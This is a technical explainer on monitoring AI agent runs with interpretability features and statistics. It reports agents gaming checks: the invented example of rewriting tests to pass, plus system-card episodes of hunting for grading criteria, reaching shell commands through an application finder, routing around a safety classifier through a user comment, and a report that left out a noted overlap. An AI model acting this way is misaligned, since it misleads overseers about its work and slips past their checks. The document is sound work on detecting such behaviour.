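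*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026), a comparison of types of robot model, has useful terms for these differences. A *memorized* feature responds to particular runs or objects, a *reactive* feature describes the current situation, and a *predictive* feature carries information about what comes next. With only a few dozen failures, memorized features can look as good as predictive ones.

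*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents MIND, a method that tests feature meanings more strictly. Its developers recorded OpenVLA on three sets of ten tasks, with 20 starting positions per task. They named features using nine tasks and 12 positions, then tested the names on the other positions and on the tenth task. A name had to be correct for at least 90% of the feature's firings, with at least 50 firings across five or more runs.

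In each set, at least 28 features kept their names when runs began from new starting positions, including features for a grasped object and an upcoming movement. Some names also held on the unseen task. No single neuron or coordinate of the raw activation passed the same test.

To detect failures, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how long it has been on recently, and how often it switches. A classifier turns these numbers into a failure score.

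| Model and setting | AUROC, named features | AUROC, raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

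As in the GPT-2 audit, the features do about as well as the raw activations. Their advantage is that a person can see which features raised the score, although this is only a partial explanation. A language model that read the feature record named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The study shows that names can transfer to the unseen task, but it gives no separate detection score for that task, so it doesn't show that failure prediction transfers.

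Timing also matters. When the developers removed the record of how long features had been on, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on the Goal tasks. Using a single pooled value per run loses the same kind of information.

The results on the physical robot are hard to distinguish from chance. The robot made only 19 attempts at one task and 22 at the other, but the developers found that simulated data cut to the same size still gave a median AUROC of 0.86 or more. They attribute the weak results to the recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in failed runs showed the failure, compared with 64–66% in simulation. The failure could take up an even smaller share of a 40,000-token agent run.

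To test whether features influence the robot, the developers also held them at a high value. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, raising the feature that predicted movement in one direction instead cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A feature can therefore predict an event accurately and still make that event less likely when raised.

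### How task, length, model and harness mislead

A feature can have a tiny p-value because it tracks any difference between passed and failed runs. Suppose 2,000 of the invented runs are about web pages and 60% of them fail, while 22.5% of the other 8,000 fail. A feature for HTML that fires in exactly the web runs will appear in 40% of failed runs and 11% of passing ones. That difference is about 33 standard errors, but it shows only that web tasks are harder. Because the feature fires in every web run, it can't distinguish the failed ones from the successful ones.

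Whether successful runs appear longer or shorter than failed ones can depend on which runs are compared. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, which explains at least part of the first result. The second may arise because the agents that succeed on a task are stronger agents that always take more steps. A fair comparison would use repeated runs of one agent on one task, but the data contain only one run of each agent on each task. Length is a bigger problem for feature searches, because longer runs also give every feature more chances to fire.

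Different models also behave differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code tended to solve fewer tasks (ρ = −0.78 across the 19 agents), and agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more (ρ = 0.68). Each agent behaved much the same way on simple and complex tasks, so in a corpus with several agents, a feature for early editing would mainly identify the agent. Similarly, the features in the Diplomacy study could separate two training runs without explaining what had gone wrong.

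The *harness*, the program that supplies a model's tools and workflow, can reverse what a behaviour means. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 64,380 coding runs from 126 combinations of model and harness. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48, so pooling all the runs could cancel out these effects. The researchers suggest that a string of errors in a harness built for long exploration means the agent is lost, while in one built around short cycles of editing and testing it means the agent is still working on a repair.

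They also examined why the link between success and the number of turns varied between combinations. The harness explained 64% of that variation and the model 10%. Mehtiyev and Assunção, by contrast, consider the model more important, because agents with the same model agreed on the outcome of 71–93% of tasks and agents with the same harness on 47–88%. These results are compatible, because the model may largely determine which tasks an agent can solve while the harness determines how a particular behaviour relates to its chances of success.

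One way to deal with such differences is to estimate them and subtract them. Zhao and colleagues did this in their study of 345,667 public runs, which came from 21 benchmarks. After filtering, they analysed a sample of 27,803 runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses, balancing successes and failures where they could. Their 318 features were not SAE features. They described the agent's actions, as labelled by a language model, and its choice of words. For each feature, the researchers fitted

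$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e,$$

where $y$ is the feature's value in a run, and then subtracted the task and harness terms. They first removed any harness that had run only one model, because its effect would be impossible to separate from that model's.

They then kept the 79 of 318 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. A group of these features that measured explicit planning correlated with success at 0.38. But this correlation is between model averages, and newer models both plan more and tend to be more capable, so it doesn't show that planning helps in an individual run. The adjustment also assumes that each harness shifts a feature by a fixed amount, so it can't correct for reversals like those Ma and colleagues found.

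### Compare runs of the same task

The most reliable remedy is to compare passed and failed runs of the same task, by the same model in the same harness. Suppose that task $t$ has $n_t$ runs, of which $c_t$ passed and $k_t$ contain the feature, and that $a_t$ runs did both. If the feature were unrelated to the outcome, the expected value of $a_t$ would be $k_t c_t / n_t$. The Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the differences over all tasks:

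$$Z = \frac{\sum_t \left(a_t - k_t c_t/n_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}, \qquad V_t = \frac{k_t (n_t - k_t)\, c_t (n_t - c_t)}{n_t^2 (n_t - 1)}.$$

The HTML feature now has no effect because it fires in every run of a web task, so $a_t$ equals its expected value exactly. For a rare feature, the team can get a more accurate p-value by shuffling the pass and fail labels within each task many times and recomputing the sum after each shuffle.

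Matching can also reveal behaviour that games the score. Suppose that the invented corpus consists of ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. The agent rewrites tests where it can't pass them honestly, so the 20 runs probably belong to hard tasks. Say they come from 20 different tasks, each with only three passes in ten attempts, including the rewritten one. The chance that the feature falls on a pass in all 20 tasks is

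$$0.3^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-11},$$

far below the Bonferroni threshold. The same 20 runs gave 0.0008 in the unmatched comparison because 70% of all runs pass. With one rewritten run per task, matching is enough as long as fewer than about 49% of attempts at these tasks pass.

The comparison fails if the agent rewrites the test on every attempt. All ten runs then pass, and the task drops out because it has no failures to compare. Tasks whose runs all pass or all fail can make up a fair share of a corpus. Of the 500 tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, no agent solved 55 and every agent solved 29, which left 416 for their comparison. The team should therefore read a few runs from tasks that always pass, especially tasks it expected to be hard.

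Matching also doesn't show whether a feature appeared before or after the failure. A feature for giving up will be more common in failed runs of the same task because the agent gives up after its attempts have failed. Repeating the comparison on only the first part of each run removes many such features. MIND scored LingBot-VLA runs on their opening frames for a related reason. The failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a detector that saw whole runs could have identified failures by their length.

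### When the label is a noisy flag

Instead of a test score, the team may have flags from a rule, a classifier or an LLM judge. Some flagged runs will be harmless, and some bad runs will have no flag. Let $P$ be the share of flagged runs that are truly bad, and $M$ the share of unflagged runs that are. If the flag's errors have nothing to do with the feature, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (P - M) \times \text{true difference},$$

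where each difference is between the feature's run frequencies in two groups.

Suppose a flag catches 15 of the 20 test-rewriting runs and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,980, or about 100 runs. Only 13% of the flagged runs are bad. The feature fires in every bad run and no others, so its firing rate differs by 100 percentage points between bad runs and the rest, but by only 13 points between flagged and unflagged runs. That is still overwhelming evidence, because 15 of the 20 runs where the feature fires are in a flagged group that makes up about 1% of the corpus. With the same rate of false alarms, a flag that caught just 6 of the 20 would still pass the Bonferroni threshold. An inaccurate flag for the behaviour of interest can therefore be far more useful than an accurate score for something else.

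Noise also makes effect sizes look smaller, so a cutoff such as $d = 0.8$ would remove most of what the team wants to find. The exact test and a ranked list work better than a cutoff.

Errors related to the features do more damage. If a judge flags any run that contains the word "workaround", the leading features will be about workarounds, including harmless ones, and will reflect the judge's habits. Matching by task helps when the judge is stricter on some tasks than on others, but not when it reacts to certain words. To detect this problem, a person should read a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs without seeing the flags, decide which are bad, and check whether the leading features still differ between the good and bad runs. Extra runs in which those features fire should be added to the sample, because a random one would contain too few.

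If the team divides runs into windows and gives each window the label of the whole run, the window labels can be noisy even when the run's label is correct, because most windows of a failed run may show competent work. MIND left out the frames of failed runs from before the failure began. It dated the failure from the last time the robot dropped the object or from the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. For a coding agent, the team could keep only the windows from the last test failure that the agent never repaired onward. In a run where the agent rewrote a test, that leaves the passage in which it gives up on the code and edits the test.

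## Flag rare features, extreme values and odd combinations

The comparisons so far need a second set of runs, a score or a flag. A team with none of these can still measure how unusual each run is within the corpus. It can look for features that few other runs have, extreme values on features that many runs have, and pairs of features that don't normally occur together. These measurements can't separate bad runs from merely odd ones, which is why much of the work is keeping the list of unusual runs short enough to read.

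### Rare features

The *rarity* of a feature is the negative logarithm of its run frequency, $-\ln p_i$. A feature that fires in every run scores zero, and each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2.3. These are some invented values:

| Feature label | Runs in which it fires | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| Database errors | 500 | 3.0 |
| Weakening a test | 20 | 6.2 |
| An obscure file format | 1 | 9.2 |

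Thousands of features fire in a long run, so the team has to combine their scores. It can take the highest or add them up. If $F$ is the set of features that fire in a run,

$$R_{\max} = \max_{i \in F}\,(-\ln p_i), \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in F} (-\ln p_i).$$

When runs are ranked by their maximum score, features that fire in only one run can easily crowd the top of the list. Suppose 5,000 features in the invented corpus fire in one run each. If they are spread at random, about 3,900 runs have at least one of them and tie for first place with a score of 9.2. The 20 runs that contain a rewritten test get a score of 6.2 and rank below all of these, unless they also contain a one-off feature. The team can ignore features that fire in fewer than five runs, but it then misses any behaviour that occurs only once.

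The sum has the opposite weakness. If 10,000 features each fire independently in 10% of runs, they contribute about 2,300 to an average run's sum, with a standard deviation of 69. A single feature with a rarity of 6.2 is too small to stand out from that variation. The sum is better at finding runs that are unusual throughout, such as one where the agent worked in a programming language that no other task used. The sum also rises with run length.

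Neither score counts features that unexpectedly fail to fire. To include them, the team can add $-\ln(1 - p_i)$ for each feature that doesn't fire. If a feature for running the full test suite fires in 9,980 of 10,000 runs, each of the 20 runs without it gets 6.2 points, the same as a run gets when the feature for weakening a test fires.

### Extreme values

The *extremeness* of a run on one feature is the share of runs in the corpus that have a lower pooled value. For a feature that fires in 20 runs, extremeness adds almost no information beyond rarity, since any firing puts a run above 99.8% of the others. Extremeness is more useful for common features. Suppose the dictionary has only a general feature for editing tests, which fires in 6,000 runs. Its rarity is 0.5, which doesn't help. But if it fires most strongly when the agent replaces an expected value, the 20 runs where that happens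 could still be among the top 1%.

A percentile keeps only the order of the values, so a run gets the same score whether it is barely or far ahead of the next one. Longer runs also have more chances to reach a high maximum, so the team should rank each run against others of similar length.

### Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview

The fullest public account of such a search on agent runs is Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The card describes how Anthropic monitored transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

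Anthropic trained an SAE on the model itself, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers started from a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts to identify the features for each concept. The researchers also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

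They then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and took each feature's maximum over the transcript. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a *calibration set*, a separate collection of transcripts used to set the thresholds. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline discarded clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. It filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters.

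Anthropic describes three of the many episodes that this process found:

- A feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria.
- Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired when the model could not finish a browser task with its tools. It opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands.
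- A feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired when the model had to delete some files but had no tool for it. It emptied the files instead.

A bug in the training environment contributed to the third episode by removing the deletion tool. The model's solution worked, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. A search like this can therefore find broken tasks as well as bad behaviour. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found, but never used the feature values directly as a training signal.

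These episodes show that the method can find real problems in training data, but they are selected successes. In all three, the transcript contains the suspicious action, so an LLM judge reading the same text might have found it too. The card's account of the monitoring leaves out how many transcripts Anthropic sampled, how many features it watched, how many flags it got and what share of those flags led to a real problem. It also doesn't estimate what the process missed or describe the calibration set. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, lists a feature numbered 2,527,250, so the dictionary probably has more than 2.5 million features.

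A separate investigation in the same card shows that features may reveal something the text doesn't state, but that high values need careful interpretation. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy fired, although the comment mentioned neither. But another tool, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

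A very high value can also accompany good behaviour. In another transcript, the model was searching a program's memory for credentials. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Amplifying a feature isn't the same as finding a naturally high value, but the result suggests that the runs with the highest values for such a feature may include refusals as well as violations.

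### What a later card describes

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a different process, also used earlier for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Behavioural monitors first flag transcripts as concerning. A Claude-based investigator then examines each one with a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates the activation at each token into a short description. The investigator looks for descriptions that conflict with the model's stated reasoning or include information the model did not write. Claude clusters the findings, and people review them.

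In one case, the model noticed while auditing expenses that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader who might be lenient, although the task had not mentioned one. The final report included the double-counted total but didn't note the overlap.

Such a mismatch would be hard to find from the text alone. But the process examines only transcripts that another monitor has already flagged, so it explains suspicious runs but doesn't find new ones among those that look normal. The descriptions can also be wrong, and Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that this kind of tool may invent details. The Opus 5 card's section on model internals doesn't mention the earlier SAE flags, so it's unclear whether Anthropic still uses them.

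### How many runs a threshold flags

The 99th percentile sounds strict, but it applies to each feature separately. If the team watches $m$ independent features and flags every run in the top share $q$ of at least one, the share of runs flagged is

$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

For the 10,000 invented runs, this gives:

| Features watched | Top share of each | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 6,340 |
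| 100 | 0.1% | about 950 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 65,536 | 0.01% | about 9,986 |

When the team flags every run in the top 1% on any of 100 features, it flags 63% of the corpus. This hardly helps it find the 20 runs with a rewritten test, because even if all 20 are flagged, they make up only 0.3% of the flagged runs, compared with 0.2% of the whole corpus.

With a threshold at the top 0.01%, each feature flags a single run, and the total falls to about 1% of the corpus. A feature for weakening a test would flag only one of the 20 runs. That may be enough, because a person who reads that run can write a rule for edits to test files and find the other 19. A strict threshold therefore matters less when searching for new kinds of behaviour than when counting how often they occur.

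If the team watches the whole dictionary, as in the last row, it will flag almost every run, because each of those runs is the most extreme in the corpus on some feature. Real dictionaries have dead features, which flag nothing, but 20,000 live features would still flag 86% of the runs.

Features that fire in fewer than 1% of runs shorten the list somewhat compared with the formula's prediction, because their 99th percentile is zero and they flag only the runs in which they fire. Correlation between features usually has a larger effect. If the 100 features are 20 groups of five near-duplicates, they behave like 20 features and flag about 18% of runs with a top-1% cutoff. If all 100 were copies of one feature, they would flag 1%. Features that peak in the same runs less often than chance lengthen the list, and 100 features whose top runs never overlapped would flag the entire corpus.

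Correlation between features changes the number of flagged runs but not the total number of flags. Flagging the top 1% of runs on each of 100 common features always produces 10,000 flags. Flagged runs average 1.6 flags each if the features are independent and 5.5 with the 20 groups, so ranking runs by their number of flags is risky. If the features were independent, only about 34 of the 10,000 runs would have five or more flags by chance, and five flags would seem unusual. But a single event can set off five near-duplicate features at once. The team should combine features that fire on the same passages and count each group once.

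Checking 10,000 passages at one minute each takes about 170 hours, even if the search stores the position of each strong firing. A search therefore needs the kind of clustering and filtering that Anthropic used. If 300 flags come from agents reading the same security manual, a reader can dismiss them together after checking a few. Counting only tokens that the agent wrote would remove many of these flags before grouping.

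The choice of calibration set also affects the number of flags. If the team computes percentiles within the corpus, each common feature flags 1% of runs, whether the agent misbehaved in none of them or in half. If the team uses a fixed set of earlier runs instead, the share can change. A feature that exceeds its old threshold in 6% of runs has become stronger or more common, which is useful to know. But the calibration set must be large enough for the chosen percentile. With 10,000 runs, the highest value alone determines the top 0.01%, so one strange run can make the threshold far too high.

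### Odd pairs of features

A run may contain no rare feature and no extreme value but still combine things that seldom go together. A common measure for this is *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). If features $i$ and $j$ fire in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the runs, and both fire in a share $p_{ij}$, then

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\ln p_{ij}}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often the features occur together to how often they would by chance. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Features that always fire together score 1, unrelated features score 0, and the score approaches −1 as runs with both features become rarer than chance predicts.

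Suppose that a feature for replacing an expected value fires in 200 of the invented runs, and one for giving up on a bug fires in 100. By chance they would share two runs, but in fact they share 20:

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\big(0.002 / (0.02 \times 0.01)\big)}{-\ln 0.002} = \frac{2.30}{6.21} = 0.37.$$

A low score can also point to unusual runs. Suppose two features are common, with one for reporting success firing in 7,000 runs and one for a bug that remains unfixed firing in 3,000. They would share 2,100 runs by chance but share only 20, which gives an NPMI of −0.75. The high score in the earlier example revealed two actions that tend to go together, whereas this low score reveals a pattern that nearly every run follows, so the 20 exceptions are the runs to read. The exceptions may also be false positives, because a feature for unfixed bugs that misfires in 0.3% of successful runs would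 produce about as many.

A dictionary of 65,536 features has 2.1 billion pairs, which is a serious problem because the rarest features give the most extreme scores. Among 5,000 features that fire in one run each, about 1,250 pairs will share a run by chance, and each will get a perfect score of 1. The team therefore has to require each pair to share a minimum number of runs.

### A test with planted pairs

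Jiang and colleagues tested whether high NPMI scores can reveal a few unusual texts in a collection. Because many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings, as measured by a text-embedding model. They then added 10 texts written by a language model to 990 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and articles. There were three kinds of planted text:

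- Croatian text with many emojis
- a discussion of baseball rules in slang
- conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone

The last kind contains two links, one from economics to the tone and one from economics to the political view. The SAE method recovered pairs for the planted links. As a baseline, the researchers gave the texts to a language model and asked for up to 10 correlations between meaningfully different features. The model found the planted links only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

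They repeated the test with 10,000 texts. The language model couldn't process that many at once, so it processed them in 10 batches of 1,000. The table gives the number of batches in which it reported each link, for three shares of planted texts.

| Planted link | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
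| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The 0.2% column matches the share of runs with a rewritten test in the invented corpus. At that rate, the language model reported a planted link once in 40 chances. Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE method could recover the links in the larger collection, and that relevant pairs made up a larger share of its list as the number of planted texts grew.

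The comparison favours the SAE method in two ways. At the lowest rate, each batch given to the language model contained only about two planted texts, while the SAE method counted over all 10,000 texts. The language model also succeeded only if the link was among its 10 answers, whereas the SAE method succeeded if a relevant pair appeared anywhere on a list of any length. When the researchers asked for correlations in ordinary Pile texts, the language model mostly listed strong and obvious ones, such as programming topics with a question-and-answer format. It may have detected some of the planted links but left them out because others were more common.

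The researchers also knew what to look for. They identified relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords, and they counted a feature for Russian or any Slavic language towards the Croatian link. The test therefore shows that counting pairs keeps weak links on the list, but not that a person who didn't know the answer would pick them out.

Another result from the same project is more convincing on that point. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 training examples for Tülu 3, an open language model, and paired features of the prompts with features of the responses. Features for mathematics, lists and formulas in the prompt often occurred with a feature for hope in the response, because answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 had learned to write this phrase, even in answers to some coding problems, while a comparable Llama model never wrote it. Nobody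 had planted the link for the test, and the language-model baseline had missed it.

A team could use the same approach to pair features of the tool results with features of the agent's own text. It could, for example, look for runs in which a test fails and the agent then reports success. But three of the project's settings would need to change:

- **Label similarity.** "Failing test" and "replacing a test's expected value" have similar labels, so the filter for obvious pairs would probably remove the combination that matters most.
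- **The score threshold.** In the larger test, the researchers kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8. If two equally common features share 20 of 10,000 runs, each can fire in at most 37 runs to reach that score. Features so specific would probably stand out by rarity alone.
- **The unit of text.** The project's documents were short. In a run of 40,000 tokens, a great many features fire somewhere, and two that share a run may have nothing to do with each other. Counting pairs within shorter stretches avoids this, but it misses a failure and a test edit that are 5,000 tokens apart.

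The project also removed pairs that mostly fired on the same or neighbouring tokens. These are often two poorly labelled features for one concept. The same filter would be useful for agent runs.

### A chosen list or the whole dictionary

A list of chosen features keeps the number of flags manageable, and the people who read them know why each feature is there. But it misses concepts that nobody put on the list. Choosing features by label also misses features that have no label, which may include many of the harmful ones. Anthropic's method avoids this problem because contrasting texts can identify unlabeled features.

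However, a list doesn't have to name the exact behaviour. A general feature for guilt flagged the episode in which a model without a deletion tool emptied files, so nobody at Anthropic needed to foresee that behaviour. Similarly, the invented team might find test rewriting with a feature for deception or cheating, if the agent's activations represent the act that way. But an agent that sincerely believes the old expected value was wrong could rewrite the test without activating either feature.

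Searching the whole dictionary covers more of these cases, but with one flag per feature, it marks nearly every run. The team can shorten the list by asking a language model to rate the feature labels, as Yan and colleagues did in their Diplomacy study, and by dropping features for punctuation, file formats and programming languages. This partly undermines the purpose of the search, because the ratings again depend on what seems important beforehand.

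Dividing the reading time is probably best. With 100 hours available, the team could spend 70 on a list of broad concepts with strict thresholds and 30 on features drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary, including those without labels. For the random features, it could read the passages where each feature is strongest. At one minute per feature, 30 hours covers 1,800 features, or about 3% of the dictionary. The team can add any useful ones to the list, just as Anthropic added features it had come across in individual transcripts.

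## Cluster whole runs and look at the small groups

Some unusual runs don't stand out on any single feature or pair of features. Clustering groups runs by their full rows of feature statistics, and a person then reads a few runs from each group. The small groups matter most in this search, but common methods tend to merge them into large ones, and analysts often ignore those that remain.

The work has six steps:

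1. Make one vector per run, either the row of pooled features or the average of the reader model's raw activations. The raw average is shorter, but its entries have no labels.
2. Remove the part of the vector that the task explains.
3. Give rare features more weight.
4. Choose a measure of similarity.
5. Run a clustering algorithm.
6. Read runs from each group, and list the features that fire more often inside it than outside.

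The two usual measures of similarity are *cosine similarity*, for vectors of pooled values, and *Jaccard similarity*, for sets of features that fired:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert}, \qquad J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall size of a vector, so doubling every value in a run's vector doesn't change its similarity to other runs. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in at least one of them.

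### Why runs on the same task end up together

Suppose each invented run has 1,000 features that fire in 99% of all runs, and 300 that fire only in the ten runs on its task. A run with a rewritten test has five more features, which fire only in the 20 runs with rewritten tests. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of two pairs of runs. The weighted versions count each feature as its rarity, $-\ln p_i$, instead of as 1.

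| Features used | Both rewrite a test, different tasks | Same task, only one rewrites a test |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weight | 0.63 | 0.996 |
| All, weighted by rarity | 0.01 | 0.985 |
| Task features removed, equal weight | 1 | 0.995 |
| Task features removed, weighted by rarity | 1 | 0.24 |

If we compare all features, runs on the same task look almost identical, and the two runs that rewrote tests look quite different from each other. Giving rare features more weight makes this worse on its own, because task features are rare too. Test rewriting clearly separates the runs only after we remove the task features and weight the rest. In real rows, thousands of moderately common features also differ between runs for no interesting reason.

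The task affects how similar two runs look even when their vectors contain nothing about its subject. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agent logs, examined 10,515 runs in which four agents judged whether a code scanner's warnings were correct. Each run's vector counted how often the agent did each kind of thing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. The average cosine similarity was 0.58 between runs by different models on the same warning, but 0.29 between runs by the same model on different warnings, only slightly above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. Leaving tool results out of the count therefore won't remove the task's influence, because the task also determines much of what the agent does.

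### Subtract the task's average

If the corpus has several runs of each task, the team can subtract the task's mean vector from each of them:

$$\mathbf{r}_j = \mathbf{x}_j - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{l=1}^{m} \mathbf{x}_l,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs on that task. Suppose that a behaviour adds the same vector $\mathbf{b}$ to $k$ of the $m$ runs. After the subtraction, those runs keep $(1 - k/m)\,\mathbf{b}$. If the agent rewrites a test in one attempt out of ten, 90% of the difference remains. If it does so in nine, only 10% remains, and the honest run becomes the odd one. If it does so in all ten, the difference disappears. A task with only one run leaves a vector of zeros, so for such tasks the team would have to subtract the average of similar tasks, for example those from the same repository.

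Differences in behaviour can still be detectable after this averaging. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) generated 50 runs per task and model on tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed. They turned each action and tool result into a vector with a text-embedding model and averaged the vectors over the run. They predicted whether a new run had succeeded by whether its average was closer to that of the successful runs or the failed runs on the same task. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.90 for nine combinations of benchmark and model. But this test used labelled runs and a common outcome. A clustering algorithm has no labels, so it could split the same runs by some other difference.

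### Keep only the features that bear on a question

SAE features are another remedy, because an analyst can select them by label. Jiang and colleagues tested this by recording which features fired in each text, computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair of texts, and applying *spectral clustering*. This method treats the texts as a network and splits it where the similarities are weak. To cluster by a chosen property, they kept only the features whose labels resembled a phrase describing that property. They compared the results with those from an ordinary text embedding and from an instruction-tuned one, which takes a written instruction about what to cluster by.

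A test with known answers used 960 generated news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. The selected SAE features could separate the paragraphs by each of these four properties, while both embeddings kept grouping them by topic.

They also clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, this time without known answers. To measure accuracy, they asked a language model to assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it. They also computed a z-score for how close together a cluster's members are in the ordinary embedding, compared with a random set of texts. A score near zero means clustering on the embedding would not have found the group.

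| Method | What the three clusters have in common | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | Subject: time, money, counting objects | 0.42, 0.94, 0.98 | −16.0, −45.9, −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned embedding | The same subjects | 0.52, 0.98, 0.88 | −15.0, −40.1, −21.6 |
| 500 SAE features about step-by-step reasoning | How the solution explains itself | 0.75, 0.55, 0.73 | −2.4, −4.2, −4.3 |

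The SAE clusters are new but somewhat less distinct. One contains solutions that use "First" and "Then", and another contains solutions that connect steps with "so" and "since". The instruction-tuned embedding grouped solutions by subject, even though its instruction was to cluster by reasoning style.

Results on film descriptions from IMDb were weaker. When Jiang and colleagues clustered the descriptions by how they present their characters, the five SAE clusters had an average accuracy of 0.40, and the worst scored 0.17, no better than random assignment to the five clusters. The instruction-tuned embedding averaged 0.64, though it mostly grouped the descriptions by genre. With all features, the SAE clusters reflected how a description begins, for example with "The story of". The paper prints identical scores for those clusters and the ordinary embedding's, probably through a copying error,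 so it isn't clear how good the SAE clusters were.

None of the methods reproduced the human labels when clustering tweets by sentiment or emotion. Jiang and colleagues point out that a dictionary may have many features for sadness and few for surprise, in which case clustering will separate kinds of sadness. Similarly, if a dictionary had hundreds of features for Python errors and five for giving up, clustering would mostly group agent runs by their errors.

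In the invented corpus, the team could select features related to the question "How does the agent respond to a failing test?" without suspecting that agents rewrite tests. However, the selection drops unlabeled features, and the experiment does not test groups as small as 0.2% of a collection.

### Three methods and a group of 20

*k-means* is the most common clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for centres that make the total squared distance from each run to its nearest centre as small as possible. Splitting a cluster into parts with $a$ and $b$ runs, whose averages are a distance $\delta$ apart, lowers that total by

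$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,\delta^2.$$

Separating 20 unusual runs from 480 others lowers the within-cluster sum of squares by $19.2\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the means of the two groups. Cutting a group of 1,000 ordinary runs in half lowers it by $250\,\delta^2$. Separating the 20 runs is therefore the better split only if their mean is more than about 3.6 times as far from the mean of the other 480 as the means of the two halves are from each other.

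With 20 clusters, the average cluster has 500 runs, so the test-rewriting runs could easily all end up in one of that size. If the team reads ten runs from it at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \binom{480}{10} \Big/ \binom{500}{10} \approx 0.34.$$

Reading ten runs from every cluster means reading 200 runs. Reading 200 from the whole corpus without clustering gives a 0.33 chance of finding at least one of the 20 unusual runs, so clustering adds almost nothing. If the team reads the ten runs nearest each cluster's centre, as people often do to see what a cluster is about, it will probably miss all 20 unusual runs, because they differ from the typical member.

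More clusters help if the unusual runs stay together. If all 20 were in one cluster of 50, reading one run from each of 200 clusters that size would give a 40% chance of finding one, for the same amount of reading. Reading ten runs from that cluster would raise the chance to 99.7%.

*Density-based* methods such as HDBSCAN form clusters where runs lie close together and mark the rest as noise. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. The 20 runs can form their own cluster if the minimum is 10, but not if it is 50.

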